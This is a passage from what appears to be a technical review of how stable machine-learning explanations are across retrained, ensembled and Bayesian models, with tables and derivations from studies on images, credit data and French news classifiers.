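|---|---|
| Single network | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.66 |
| 5th percentile | 0.61 |
| 50th percentile | 0.68 |
| 95th percentile | 0.72 |
| 99th percentile | 0.72 |

They suggest using high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the main danger, and low percentiles to direct a pathologist to the most certain regions. The differences between the summaries are small compared with the standard deviation across patches, which is about 0.17. The scores also measure agreement with pathologists, which reflects plausibility more than faithfulness. A network could classify a patch correctly using the tissue around a tumour.

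Bykov and colleagues don't report whether the variance of the predictions correlates with the variance of the heat maps, although they could have compared the two image by image. They do print a map showing the prediction variance of every patch of one slide. They also don't compare the heat maps of correct and incorrect predictions.

### Averaged heat maps under attack

A mean heat map can be stable even if the individual ones are not. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) tested this with adversarial attacks, which are slight changes to an image designed to change its classification. The attacks make each pixel lighter or darker depending on the gradient of the loss. The paper measured one form of input stability, the overlap between the most relevant pixels (usually the top 20%) before and after the attack.

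They argue that averaging helps because real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. Training determines what a network does with realistic images, but not how its output changes in directions that lead away from them. Gradients in those directions can be large, and the same gradients that attacks exploit also appear in the heat map.

Suppose that every training example has the form $(x_1, 0)$ and that the correct output is $x_1$. The network $f(x)=x_1+c\,x_2$ then fits perfectly for any value of $c$. For the input $(1, 0)$, the networks with $c = 10$ and $c = -10$ both output 1, and multiplying the gradient by the input gives both the attributions $(1, 0)$. An attack on the network with $c = 10$ that changes each feature by 0.2 moves the input to $(0.8, -0.2)$.

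| | Input (1, 0) | Input (0.8, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output and attributions, c = 10 | 1; (1, 0) | −1.2; (0.8, −2) |
| Output and attributions, c = −10 | 1; (1, 0) | 2.8; (0.8, 2) |
| Output and attributions, average | 1; (1, 0) | 0.8; (0.8, 0) |
| Prediction variance | 0 | 4 |

In each network, the attack makes the second feature the most important, but the average hardly changes because the two errors cancel. The prediction variance at the original input can't be used to anticipate this, since the networks disagree only after the attack.

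Carbone and colleagues prove a general version of this cancellation. For any set of weights that fits the data, another set fits equally well and has the opposite gradient in the directions that lead away from the data. If both sets have the same prior probability, they also have the same posterior probability, so these gradients average to zero. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, unlimited training data, complete convergence and an exact posterior average.

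How much averaging helps in a finite sample depends on how varied the changes are. Let $d_t$ be the change that an attack causes in network t's attributions, and $\bar d$ the average change. Then

$$\|\bar d\|^2=\frac1T\sum_t\|d_t\|^2-\frac1T\sum_t\|d_t-\bar d\|^2 .$$

The squared change in the mean heat map equals the average squared change in the individual maps minus the variance of those changes. In the example, this is 4.04 − 4 = 0.04. If all the networks' heat maps change in the same way, averaging doesn't reduce the change. Disagreement between networks can therefore make the averaged explanation more stable, provided their explanations respond differently to the attack.

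Carbone and colleagues tested 500 images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They sampled up to 100 networks from the posterior, using either a Gaussian approximation or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that approaches the exact posterior if run long enough. In one MNIST example, where the attack failed to change the predicted class, the overlap of the top 30% of pixels was 0.46 for a single network and 0.68 for the average of 100 sampled networks. Across MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the averaged explanations were considerably more stable than those of single networks, including networks trained on attacked images for robustness. They were also more stable under attacks aimed directly at the heat map.

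The improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest. Carbone and colleagues suggest that the conditions of their theorem probably don't hold there, because the images are more complex and the dataset is relatively small. This leaves some doubt about whether the improvement would extend to larger photographs, which they did not test because Bayesian training of very deep networks takes too much computation.

It is also somewhat unclear what the scores measure. Carbone and colleagues describe the Bayesian explanation as an average of heat maps, but their formula averages the networks' individual overlap scores, and the cancellation argument applies only to averaged heat maps. They also designed each attack for the model it targeted. Where gradients cancel, an attack on the averaged network has a smaller gradient to follow, so part of the stability may come from weaker attacks.

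Carbone and colleagues compared the stability of explanations and predictions image by image. They scored the stability of a prediction as one minus the largest change in any class probability under the attack. With sampled networks, this score had a strong positive rank correlation with the overlap of the heat maps, especially when they averaged more networks. With single networks, the explanation could change a great deal even when the prediction hardly changed. Both scores describe the response to an attack, and the study did not measure how much the sampled networks disagreed about the original image.

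### Training data as a shared cause

Epistemic uncertainty could make predictions and explanations vary together, since limited data leaves both underdetermined. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) examines how the uncertainty of explanations depends on the amount of training data. For each pixel, it aims to construct an interval that contains the best possible model's attribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

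The best model is unknown, so the method uses simulation to estimate the error in an explanation. It draws a network from a prior distribution, treats it as the truth and uses it to relabel the training images. It then trains a new network on these labels and measures how far its explanation is from that of the drawn network. Repeating this many times shows how large the error usually is. The interval for the real data is the trained network's attribution plus or minus a margin large enough to cover the error in, say, 95% of the simulated cases.

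Marx and colleagues applied this to convolutional networks trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 MNIST digits, using Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. For the same digit, the intervals narrowed rapidly with more training examples, and with 10,000 the uncertainty was negligible. They show the interval widths as heat maps but don't give numbers.

The result partly depends on the prior. A Gaussian prior over all the weights of a convolutional network is hard to justify, so the experiments also used a prior centred on a network partly trained on other digits. The 95% guarantee holds on average over models drawn from the prior, so it may not hold for the actual training set.

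A simple linear model shows why more data should reduce both kinds of variance. If n training examples determine all the weights and the labels have noise of variance σ², the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately $\sigma^2S^{-1}/n$, where S is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the examples. With a baseline of zero, the prediction variance and the explanation variance of feature j are

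$$V(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,x^{\top}S^{-1}x,\qquad E_j(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,x_j^2\,(S^{-1})_{jj}.$$

Increasing the number of training examples from 10 to 1,000 divides both variances by 100. A study comparing models trained on different amounts of data would therefore find that unstable predictions and unstable explanations go together. That finding would not show which of two images has the less stable explanation when the training set is the same.

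With correlated features, the two kinds of variance can diverge even when limited data causes both. One simulation by Marx and colleagues used 100 examples, a noise variance of 1, and two features with a correlation of 0.99. Putting these values into the formulas above gives the following results.

| Input | Prediction variance | Explanation variance of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.50 |
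| (1, −1) | 2.0 | 0.50 |

The data determine the sum of the two weights well, but only weakly constrain how it is divided between them. The models therefore agree about the first input, whose features are related in the usual way, and disagree strongly about the second. The explanations vary equally for both inputs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, so something similar could happen with images. Low prediction variance would then not indicate a stable explanation.

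The same simulation suggests that the spread of an ensemble's explanations can understate the uncertainty. Marx and colleagues fitted 100 regularised linear models and used the range of their explanations to form 95% intervals, but these contained the true explanation only 51% of the time. Intervals from their own method contained it 96% of the time and were about four times as wide. Regularisation tends to divide the weight evenly between correlated features, so the fitted models can all give similar explanations that are wrong.

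Marx and colleagues don't compare the interval widths with prediction variance or with errors, either for individual digits or on average. Their experiment is evidence that limited data can make explanations unstable, but it doesn't show that the digits with the highest prediction variance have the least stable explanations.

### Whether the spread depends on what the network has learned

An explanation variance map is useful only if it depends on what the network has learned. In their sanity checks, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also tested a small CIFAR-10 network with Monte Carlo dropout. They compared its explanations with those of the same architecture trained on random labels, from which it could learn nothing that applies to new images. An SSIM of 1 between the two sets of explanations would mean that random labels made no difference.

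| Explanation method | SSIM of the mean heat maps | SSIM of the maps of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.25 | 0.51 |

Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that it and Integrated Gradients both pass, because all the values are below 1. This standard is lenient for Integrated Gradients, whose map of the spread was nearly the same whether the labels were real or random, possibly because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. The outline of the picture would then appear in the map whatever the network had learned.

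SSIM also doesn't show whether the spread increased, as it should when a network loses what it has learned. When Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye randomised this network's weights layer by layer in one example, the Integrated Gradients maps of both the mean and the spread became almost blank, which looks more like a decrease in spread.

They write that an explanation's uncertainty should be related to its correctness, but they test only damaged networks. They don't examine whether images with a larger spread also have higher prediction variance or more classification errors.

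### Correct and incorrect predictions

*VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) compares correct and incorrect predictions, but measures a different kind of variance. It uses a single network and varies the question that the explanation answers. If the network classifies a photograph as a bull mastiff, *VOICE* computes heat maps for why it is a bull mastiff rather than a boxer, rather than a tiger cat, and so on for every class with a probability above 0.00001. It then takes the variance of the heat maps at each pixel.

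They summarise the resulting variance map with two measures. The first is its overlap with the ordinary explanation, calculated as the number of pixels highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in at least one. A high overlap means the explanation is uncertain about the region it attributes the prediction to. The second is the variance map's mean divided by its standard deviation across pixels, which is higher when the uncertainty is spread more evenly over the image.

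The tests used 500 ImageNet photographs and six networks. These are the averages for Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heat maps from the last convolutional layer.

| Network | Overlap, correct | Overlap, incorrect | Evenness, correct | Evenness, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 1.74 |
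| VGG-16 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

The evenness score was higher for incorrect predictions in all 24 combinations of four explanation methods and six networks, and the overlap was higher in 22. Both exceptions involved the Swin Transformer. In one of them, which used a variant of Grad-CAM, the result reversed when Prabhushankar and AlRegib used a stricter threshold for what counts as highlighted.

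The consistency is impressive, but these are averages over groups of images, reported without standard deviations, and they don't show how well either score would identify an individual error. Confidence may also explain part of the difference. Incorrect predictions tend to be less certain, and a less certain network gives more classes a probability above the threshold, so its variance map combines more heat maps.

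Prabhushankar and AlRegib report that their scores behave similarly to epistemic uncertainty. They degraded CIFAR-10 images and compared the scores with the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. The scores followed the log-likelihood well for blur and changes in contrast, but less well for JPEG compression. However, a single network can also give a low log-likelihood because an image is ambiguous, so the comparison does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. Comparing correct and incorrect predictions made with the same confidence would be more informative, as would checking the scores against how much several networks disagree about each image.

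## Retrained networks that agree on the prediction but not on the reasons

Two networks trained on the same data can assign an input to the same class based on different features. If this is common, agreement on the class is a poor guide to whether an explanation would stay the same after retraining. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) give a mathematical reason to expect such differences and measure them in networks that differ only in random seed or a single training example.

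### Equal labels with unrelated gradients

Black and colleagues prove that a classifier's labels barely constrain its gradients. Their result covers any classifier that predicts the positive class where its output is above zero, and any unrelated function g that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable. A second classifier exists that gives every input the same label as the first but has the gradient of g, except within an arbitrarily small distance of the decision boundary.

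The construction adds a constant to g to make it positive wherever the original classifier predicts the positive class, and subtracts a constant to make it negative wherever the classifier predicts the negative class. These constants don't change the gradient. Close to the boundary, the construction multiplies the result by 2d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary, so that the output passes through zero without a jump.

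For example, suppose both features lie between −1 and 1, the original output is $x_1$, and g is $x_2$. Away from the boundary, the new output is $x_2+1.1$ where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2-1.1$ where it is negative. At (0.5, 0.5), both classifiers predict the positive class, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the original and (0, 1) for the new one.

The theorem covers labels, not probabilities. The outputs in the example are 0.5 and 1.6. Treated as log-odds, they correspond to probabilities of 0.62 and 0.83, so the prediction variance is not zero. Two networks with exactly the same output throughout a region would also have the same gradients there.

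Nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar explanations, however. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000(x_1-x_2))$ to a network's output never changes it by more than 0.001, but at (1, 1) it changes the gradient by 10 for the first feature and −10 for the second. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) changes by the same amounts, because the added term has this gradient along the whole line from the baseline to the input. SHAP values with the same baseline change by at most 0.002, because the two networks' outputs also differ by at most 0.001 when features are set to 0.

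Training probably doesn't produce ripples this fine. How much the gradients of real networks differ is an empirical question.

### A new seed, or one training example fewer

Black and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and two image datasets. For each dataset, they trained one set of networks that differed only in random seed and another that differed only in a single training example. Each set had 500 networks for a tabular dataset and 200 for an image dataset. They then compared the gradients of pairs of networks on the same test inputs. As a baseline, they compared one network's gradients on different inputs.

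The table gives the results for the tabular data. The second column shows how often at least two of 24 networks with different seeds disagreed about the class, and the other columns give average rank correlations.

| Dataset | Inputs with any disagreement | Same input, new seed | Same input, one example changed | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57% | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
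| Seizure (brain recordings) | 6.0% | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese credit default | 8.2% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Adult | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

On German Credit, pairs of networks trained with different seeds shared an average of only 1.4 of their five most important features. The dataset has just 1,000 records, and the networks also often disagreed about the class, so both their predictions and their explanations were unstable.

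The seizure data are stronger evidence against the idea that agreement on predictions indicates stable explanations. The networks disagreed about fewer inputs than on any other tabular dataset, but two networks' explanations of the same recording were hardly more alike than one network's explanations of two different recordings. The few recordings they disagreed about can't account for this, because even if the explanations of those had a correlation of −1, the average for the rest would be only about 0.40. The explanations may differ because each recording is a series of 178 measurements. Neighbouring measurements are probably similar, so networks can rely on different ones and still make the same predictions.

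The two image datasets gave opposite results. On Fashion-MNIST, two networks' heat maps for the same image had a structural similarity of 0.25, lower than the 0.50 between one network's heat maps for different images. On microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue, the figures were 0.82 and 0.18, respectively. All the tissue classifiers started from the same network pre-trained on ImageNet, which may have kept their explanations similar.

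These comparisons use plain gradients, which lack completeness and can be very noisy. Agreement here also means only that the networks predict the same label, so networks that output 0.55 and 0.95 count as agreeing. The averages therefore don't show how stable the explanations are when the probabilities agree too.

### What abstaining and averaging each contribute

To make predictions more consistent, Black and colleagues propose selective ensembles, which take a vote among their members and abstain if it is too close. The ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular classes and calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven. It returns the winning class only if that probability is at most α, here 0.05. The chance that it returns a class other than the one most often predicted under retraining is then at most α.

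The size of the ensemble determines how many of its models can disagree before it abstains. The binomial formula gives the following thresholds for two classes, and the last column shows the abstention rates on the seven datasets with different seeds.

| Networks | Closest vote that still gives an answer | Inputs without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 100% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.6% to 29.1% |
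| 15 | 12 to 3 | 1.8% to 20.5% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 1.4% to 16.5% |

An ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would have a probability of 0.0625 if each network voted by coin toss. Abstention rates were highest on German Credit. On every other dataset, ensembles of 20 networks abstained on less than 4% of inputs.

No two selective ensembles predicted different classes for the same test input, not counting cases where one abstained. Ordinary ensembles of 20 networks disagreed on 15.5% of German Credit inputs and on 1% to 3% of inputs in the other datasets.

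To explain an ensemble's predictions, Black and colleagues averaged its members' gradients towards the majority class. Similarity between ensembles rose steadily with the number of members, and they report that combining members this way doubled agreement on key measures on average. Abstaining improved agreement markedly further only where the ensembles abstained often, as on German Credit.

Abstaining could hardly have had a larger effect elsewhere. If an ensemble abstains on 1.4% of the seizure recordings, leaving these out can raise an average correlation by at most 0.03. Abstention also depends only on the votes, so an ensemble doesn't abstain when its networks vote alike for different reasons, as with the toy networks A and B, whose different attributions cancel in the prediction. Nearly all of the improvement in the consistency of explanations comes from averaging, while abstaining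 mainly makes the labels more consistent.

### Telling networks apart by their explanations

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed of Durham University asked in *Agree to Disagree* whether a simple classifier could identify which of two networks had produced an explanation. They trained several architectures on MNIST digits and fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a large image classifier, to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) in 77,483 chest X-rays. They then retrained each architecture with a different random seed, order of the training images or dropout rate.

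They then explained the test images with SHAP and trained a logistic regression to identify the source of each explanation. Let M be its accuracy. Guessing gives M = 0.5, and the consistency score is

$$C=1-2\,\lvert M-0.5\rvert$$

averaged over pairs of networks. It is 1 if the explanations are indistinguishable and 0 if the regression identifies every one correctly. For small convolutional networks that differed only in their seeds, M was between 0.97 and 0.98.

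| Classifier | Data | Average accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | MNIST | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| Network with two convolutional layers | MNIST | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| Support vector machine | MNIST | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | chest X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 |

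The digit results are good evidence that networks can make the same predictions but have different explanations. Two ResNets that each classify 99.4% of the images correctly must agree on at least 98.8% of them, yet the regression separated their explanations without error. On the chest X-rays, two networks that are each 75.7% accurate could disagree on nearly half of the images, so some of the differences in explanation may accompany differences in prediction.

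Watson and colleagues also compared the layers of convolutional networks trained with different seeds. The final layers were very similar, but the convolutional layers were not. This is consistent with the networks reaching the same output in different ways.

Ensembling changed little. Consistency rose from 0 for single ResNets to 0.22 for ensembles of ten, where the regression was still right about 89% of the time. An ensemble of three DenseNets was no more consistent than a single DenseNet. Averaging looks less effective here than in Black and colleagues' results, but the score measures something different. If one pixel's attribution is always 0.010 in one network and 0.011 in another, the regression can separate the two networks perfectly, although nobody would see a difference between the heat maps. Averaging can therefore shrink the differences while the regression still detects them.

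The support vector machine scored high because its training problem has a single best solution, so a new seed or order of the data leads to nearly the same classifier and therefore similar explanations. This stability doesn't mean that it relies on better features than the networks do. The score is also a check on the method, because SHAP involves random sampling, and if this noise had been enough to identify the source, the support vector machine would have scored low too.

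Watson and colleagues did not compare explanation consistency with prediction variance for individual images. The consistency score requires a whole set of explanations, so it can't be used to identify which images have unstable ones.

### Predictions, gradients and decision boundaries

The most direct test is Brunet, Anderson and Zemel's *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*. They distinguish three things that can vary between nearly equivalent models at the same input: the output, the gradient and the position of the nearest decision boundary. The boundary matters for advice because it determines what a rejected applicant would have to change to be accepted.

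The three don't have to rise together. Pairs of models with a single feature can show this. Each model's output is a straight line near the input, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Pair of models | Outputs | Slopes | Distances to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2 and 1 |
| Equal slopes | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 3 |
| Equal boundaries | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 1 and 1 |

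With straight lines, at least two of the three must differ if any does. With curved outputs, any one can differ alone.

To show the effect, Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks with different seeds on artificial data with two features and kept the most accurate 3%. Epistemic uncertainty increased away from the training data, as expected, but the gradient directions followed a different pattern. At one input, the networks agreed closely on the probability while their gradients pointed in very different directions. The decision boundary also moved considerably between networks. Comparing directions ignores the gradients' length, so some of the disagreement may be between gradients too small to matter.

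For linear regression with a penalty on large weights, they derive when an explanation can change sign. The SHAP value of feature k is its weight times its value, so the sign reverses only if the weight does. If the features are independent and have mean zero, the weights that keep the loss within ε of the optimum form an interval of width

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\tfrac1N\sum_n x_{n,k}^2+\alpha}},$$

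where N is the number of training examples and α the strength of the penalty. The interval is wide for features that vary little in the data. Positive correlation with another feature widens it further. With a negligible penalty and a correlation of 0.99, it is about seven times as wide as for independent features.

Their main experiments used three datasets on credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they formed one group of 100 networks with the same settings but different seeds, and a second group of the 36 best of 1,224 models, which also differed in their settings and sometimes in their type. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people per dataset with the same random samples for every model, so explainer noise can't account for the differences between models.

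The table shows how often two models gave different explanations for the same person, with a sample of real people as the background set. A different list means that the five most important features or their signs differed. A contradiction means that a feature in the top five of at least one explanation had the opposite sign in the other.

| Dataset | Different list, new seed | Contradiction, new seed | Different list, best models | Contradiction, best models |
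|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 67.2% | 9.3% | 90.3% | 54.9% |
| Loan delinquency | 47.1% | 10.4% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Insurance claims | 60.9% | 0.6% | 89.2% | 23.6% |

A different list can be a minor change, since the fifth and sixth features may simply have swapped places. Contradictions are more serious, and they were much rarer when only the seed changed. For comparison, when half of all applicants were accepted, two models disagreed on whether to accept a person in 4% to 13% of cases.

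For each person, Brunet and colleagues then compared the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction with the agreement between the explanations. They measured agreement as the share of the top five features that two models had in common with the same sign. If explanations were less stable when uncertainty was higher, the rank correlation should be clearly negative. For the credit card and insurance data, it ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 depending on the group of models and the type of Shapley value. For loan delinquency, it ranged from −0.34 to −0.58.

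Brunet and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty is not a reliable indicator of how uncertain an explanation is. That is fair, but calling the two unrelated would go too far, because one of the three datasets showed a correlation of −0.58. The correlation could be useful to a lender, but the lender would have to check that it holds for their own data. The results don't explain why it appeared on only one dataset. The researchers did not measure how predictions and decision boundaries vary together on the real data, and they leave advice to applicants for future work.

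This seems to conflict with Shaikhina and colleagues' finding that explanation variance was several times higher where ensemble members disagreed. The difference in measures probably explains much of the discrepancy. Explanation variance depends on the size of the attributions, and completeness ties it to the spread of the predictions, but neither applies to the overlap of signed top features. Shaikhina and colleagues also compared unusually uncertain points with the rest. A rank correlation covers the whole range, so a relation limited to a few extreme points would barely affect it. Nobody has applied both measures to the same models and people, which would settle how much each difference matters. Results from French news classifiers trained with different seeds suggest that the problem also occurs with text, not only with tables and images.

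### How many networks to average

Networks that agree on a prediction can still explain it differently, but averaging across networks can make explanations more stable. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, measured how many networks this takes. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. From these they formed 50 separate ensembles of up to 20 networks and compared the explanations of every pair of ensembles.

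A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose each network's attributions for an input consist of a part common to all networks and an independent deviation of the same typical size. If the attributions of two single networks have a correlation of r across features, those of two averages of n networks have a correlation of

$$r_n=\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}.$$

Black and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.28 for German Credit with different seeds. At that value, averages of four networks would have a correlation of 0.61, and reaching 0.9 would take about 23 networks. For Adult, where the correlation was 0.93, one network would be enough.

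Ley and colleagues used a stricter criterion, the probability that two ensembles have the same five most important features with the same signs. With gradients as explanations, this probability rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20 on the loan delinquency data, which Brunet and colleagues had also used. On a dataset of home equity loans, it was 0% for single networks and reached about 40% only with ensembles of 12. On Adult, it reached only about 60% with ensembles of 20. The number of networks one must average therefore depends on the data, and on some data 20 are far too few by this criterion.

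Ley and colleagues also developed two ways to average more networks than they train. The first makes 50 or 100 copies of a trained network, adds random noise to the weights or biases of each copy's first layer, and averages the copies. The second trains networks in pairs, together with a curve through the space of weights along which the loss stays low, and averages networks sampled from the curve. The table shows how often the top five Deep SHAP features and their signs matched.

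| Dataset | One network | Average of four | Four with both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Credit card default | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Loan delinquency | 39% | 60% | 62% |

With gradients, combining the two methods reached about 40% on the home equity data with two trained networks instead of 12, and passed 60% on Adult with four instead of 20. This reduces training but not the computation when the networks are used, because ten networks with 50 noisy copies each amount to 500 networks that have to process every input.

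Optimising for similar explanations alone could produce a worse classifier. When Ley and colleagues added more noise to the weights, the explanations could become more and more similar while test accuracy fell. They limited the noise so that accuracy dropped by no more than one percentage point.

### Whether an averaged explanation describes the model in use

An averaged explanation may not describe any single network. Suppose that, for one loan decision, two networks have attributions of 0.5 for income and 0.4 for debt, and a third has 0.1 for income and 0.6 for debt. The averages are 0.37 for income and 0.47 for debt, so debt ranks first even though income ranks first in two of the three networks. A lender that uses one of those two networks but shows applicants the average would give them the wrong main reason.

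The objection no longer applies if the lender decides by the average of the networks' outputs, because averaging their gradients, Integrated Gradients or exact SHAP values gives the explanation of that average. The lender then has to run every network for each decision and average the outputs rather than count votes. If three networks give the positive class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the majority votes for it, but the average of 0.43 favours the negative class. Black and colleagues' selective ensembles decide by vote, so the averaged gradients don't exactly describe their decision rule.

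Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) add in *Partial order*, an earlier version of their work on rankings, that the ranking from an average can reverse when the ensemble grows. In the loan example, income ranks first in the average of the first two networks, but debt moves ahead of income when the third is added.

Their rule ranks one feature above another only if every network does, so adding networks can remove a comparison but never reverse it. On two regression datasets, some comparisons held even across about 1,000 networks, but the networks did not all agree on a large part of the ranking from the average.

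This rule is strict, since a single unusual network is enough to remove a comparison. But every comparison that remains holds for all the networks in the set, including whichever one the lender uses, apart from errors in estimating the attributions.

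## French news classifiers trained with different random seeds

A new random seed can change the explanations of text classifiers, as it does for image and tabular models. The most detailed evidence comes from *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2023), by Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues at UCLouvain in Belgium. They trained classifiers to sort French press articles into news, such as agency dispatches, and opinion, such as editorials. The paper first appeared in French, and an English translation followed in October 2024.

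### 200 versions of one classifier

Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT to classify news, using 8,000 articles from the website of the broadcaster RTBF. CamemBERT is a language model with 110 million parameters, pre-trained on 138 gigabytes of French text. They fine-tuned it 200 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the added classification layers, the order of the articles, and the neurons that dropout switches off. Since all 200 models start from the same pre-trained weights, they probably differ less than 200 models trained from scratch would.

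Bogaert and colleagues wanted to compare models that nobody could rank by their predictions, so they set two conditions. The first is that the models in a group are "equivalent", meaning that the best accuracy a and the worst accuracy b do not differ significantly on the n = 1,000 test articles. They calculate

$$z=\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}},\qquad q=\frac{a+b}{2},$$

and count the difference as significant if z exceeds 1.96. All 200 models together fail this test, because their accuracies range from 93.1% to 96.6%, which gives z = 5.0. The 100 models with the closest accuracies pass it. Passing doesn't prove that the models are equally good, since a larger test set could reveal smaller differences. The second condition is that the input is "concordant", meaning that every model in the group assigns it to the same class.

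They explained the predictions with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers such as CamemBERT. This method gives each word a relevance score and adds no noise of its own.

### How similar the explanations were

The measurements cover two short texts of 49 and 51 tokens (words and punctuation marks), both classified as news. For each text, Bogaert and colleagues divided the explanations from a group of 100 models into two sets of 50 and joined each set into one long list. For the first text, each list has 50 × 49 = 2,450 values. The correlation between the lists is 1 if all the explanations are identical and about 0 if they are random. To get an interval, they used the bootstrap, repeating the calculation on 10,000 random selections from the same data.

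| Models | Accuracy | Correlation, first text | Correlation, second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6% | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.45) |
| 100 with the closest accuracies | 95.0–95.7% | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.45) |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4–96.6% | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) | 0.42 (0.35 to 0.49) |
| 50 most accurate | 95.7–96.6% | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.47 (0.38 to 0.55) |

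The correlation of 0.15 (interval 0.09 to 0.21) is for the first text and all 200 models. These models are not equivalent by the paper's own test, but the equivalent groups give similar values. The choice of text matters much more, but the intervals reflect only how much the estimate depends on which models are compared. Two texts are enough to show that explanations can change a great deal after retraining, but too few to show how much they usually change.

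The correlation also has a simple relation to explanation variance. Let S be the variance of the average relevance from word to word, and N the explanation variance averaged over the words. Each value in a list is the word's average plus one model's deviation from it. The deviations of two separately trained models are unrelated, so the lists share only the averages, and

$$r\approx\frac{S}{S+N}.$$

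The first text's correlation of 0.15 therefore means that N is between five and six times S, so a word's score depends far more on the model being explained than on the word itself. For the second text, with a correlation of 0.39, N is about one and a half times S.

Readers can also see the differences. For an article about a parliamentary motion, the models from two seeds emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the model from a third emphasised nouns for political actors, such as the words for "parties" and "government". All three classified the article correctly.

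### Simpler models and partly frozen ones

For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportions of adjectives, negations and first-person pronouns. Its training always converges to the same solution, so its explanations don't depend on the seed. But its accuracy is 88.9%, so it makes more than twice as many errors as a typical CamemBERT model. On articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*, its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 90.5% for the best CamemBERT model.

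This stability is also limited, because the experiment didn't vary the sample of training articles, and a different sample would change the regression's coefficients. The regression's word-level explanations also leave out two of its features, average word length and variety of vocabulary, because neither belongs to a particular word.

Bogaert and colleagues then used CamemBERT's unstable explanations to improve the stable model. They collected the words that ranked among the 100 most relevant in at least five of ten CamemBERT models and derived nine new features from patterns in these words, including the proportions of quoting verbs and discourse markers. Accuracy on RTBF articles hardly changed (89.6%), but on *Le Soir* it rose to 80.6%. The explanations therefore have something useful in common, even though one model's explanation may not predict another's well.

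Retraining less of the model also reduces the variation. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared fully fine-tuned CamemBERT models with "frozen" ones, in which only the added classification layers are trained. The frozen models' explanations were clearly more stable, which is unsurprising since these models share nearly all their weights. For one 51-word text, the seven most relevant words for each of 100 frozen models all came from the same ten words, whereas the fine-tuned models' top seven words together covered most of the text.

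### Variation between models and between people

People who agree that an article is opinion may also give different reasons, so some variation between explanations might be normal for this task. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 CamemBERT models with 42 French-speaking annotators on ten excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens. The annotators, 26 of whom were journalism students, chose a class for each excerpt and highlighted the words that had led them to it, using three colours to show how important each word was.

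The score for both groups is the average correlation between each explanation and the mean of all the others. This score is higher than the average correlation between pairs of explanations, because averaging the others removes most of their individual variation. If pairs correlate at r, each explanation correlates with the mean of many others at about √r, so the two texts from the 2023 study would score about 0.39 and 0.63.

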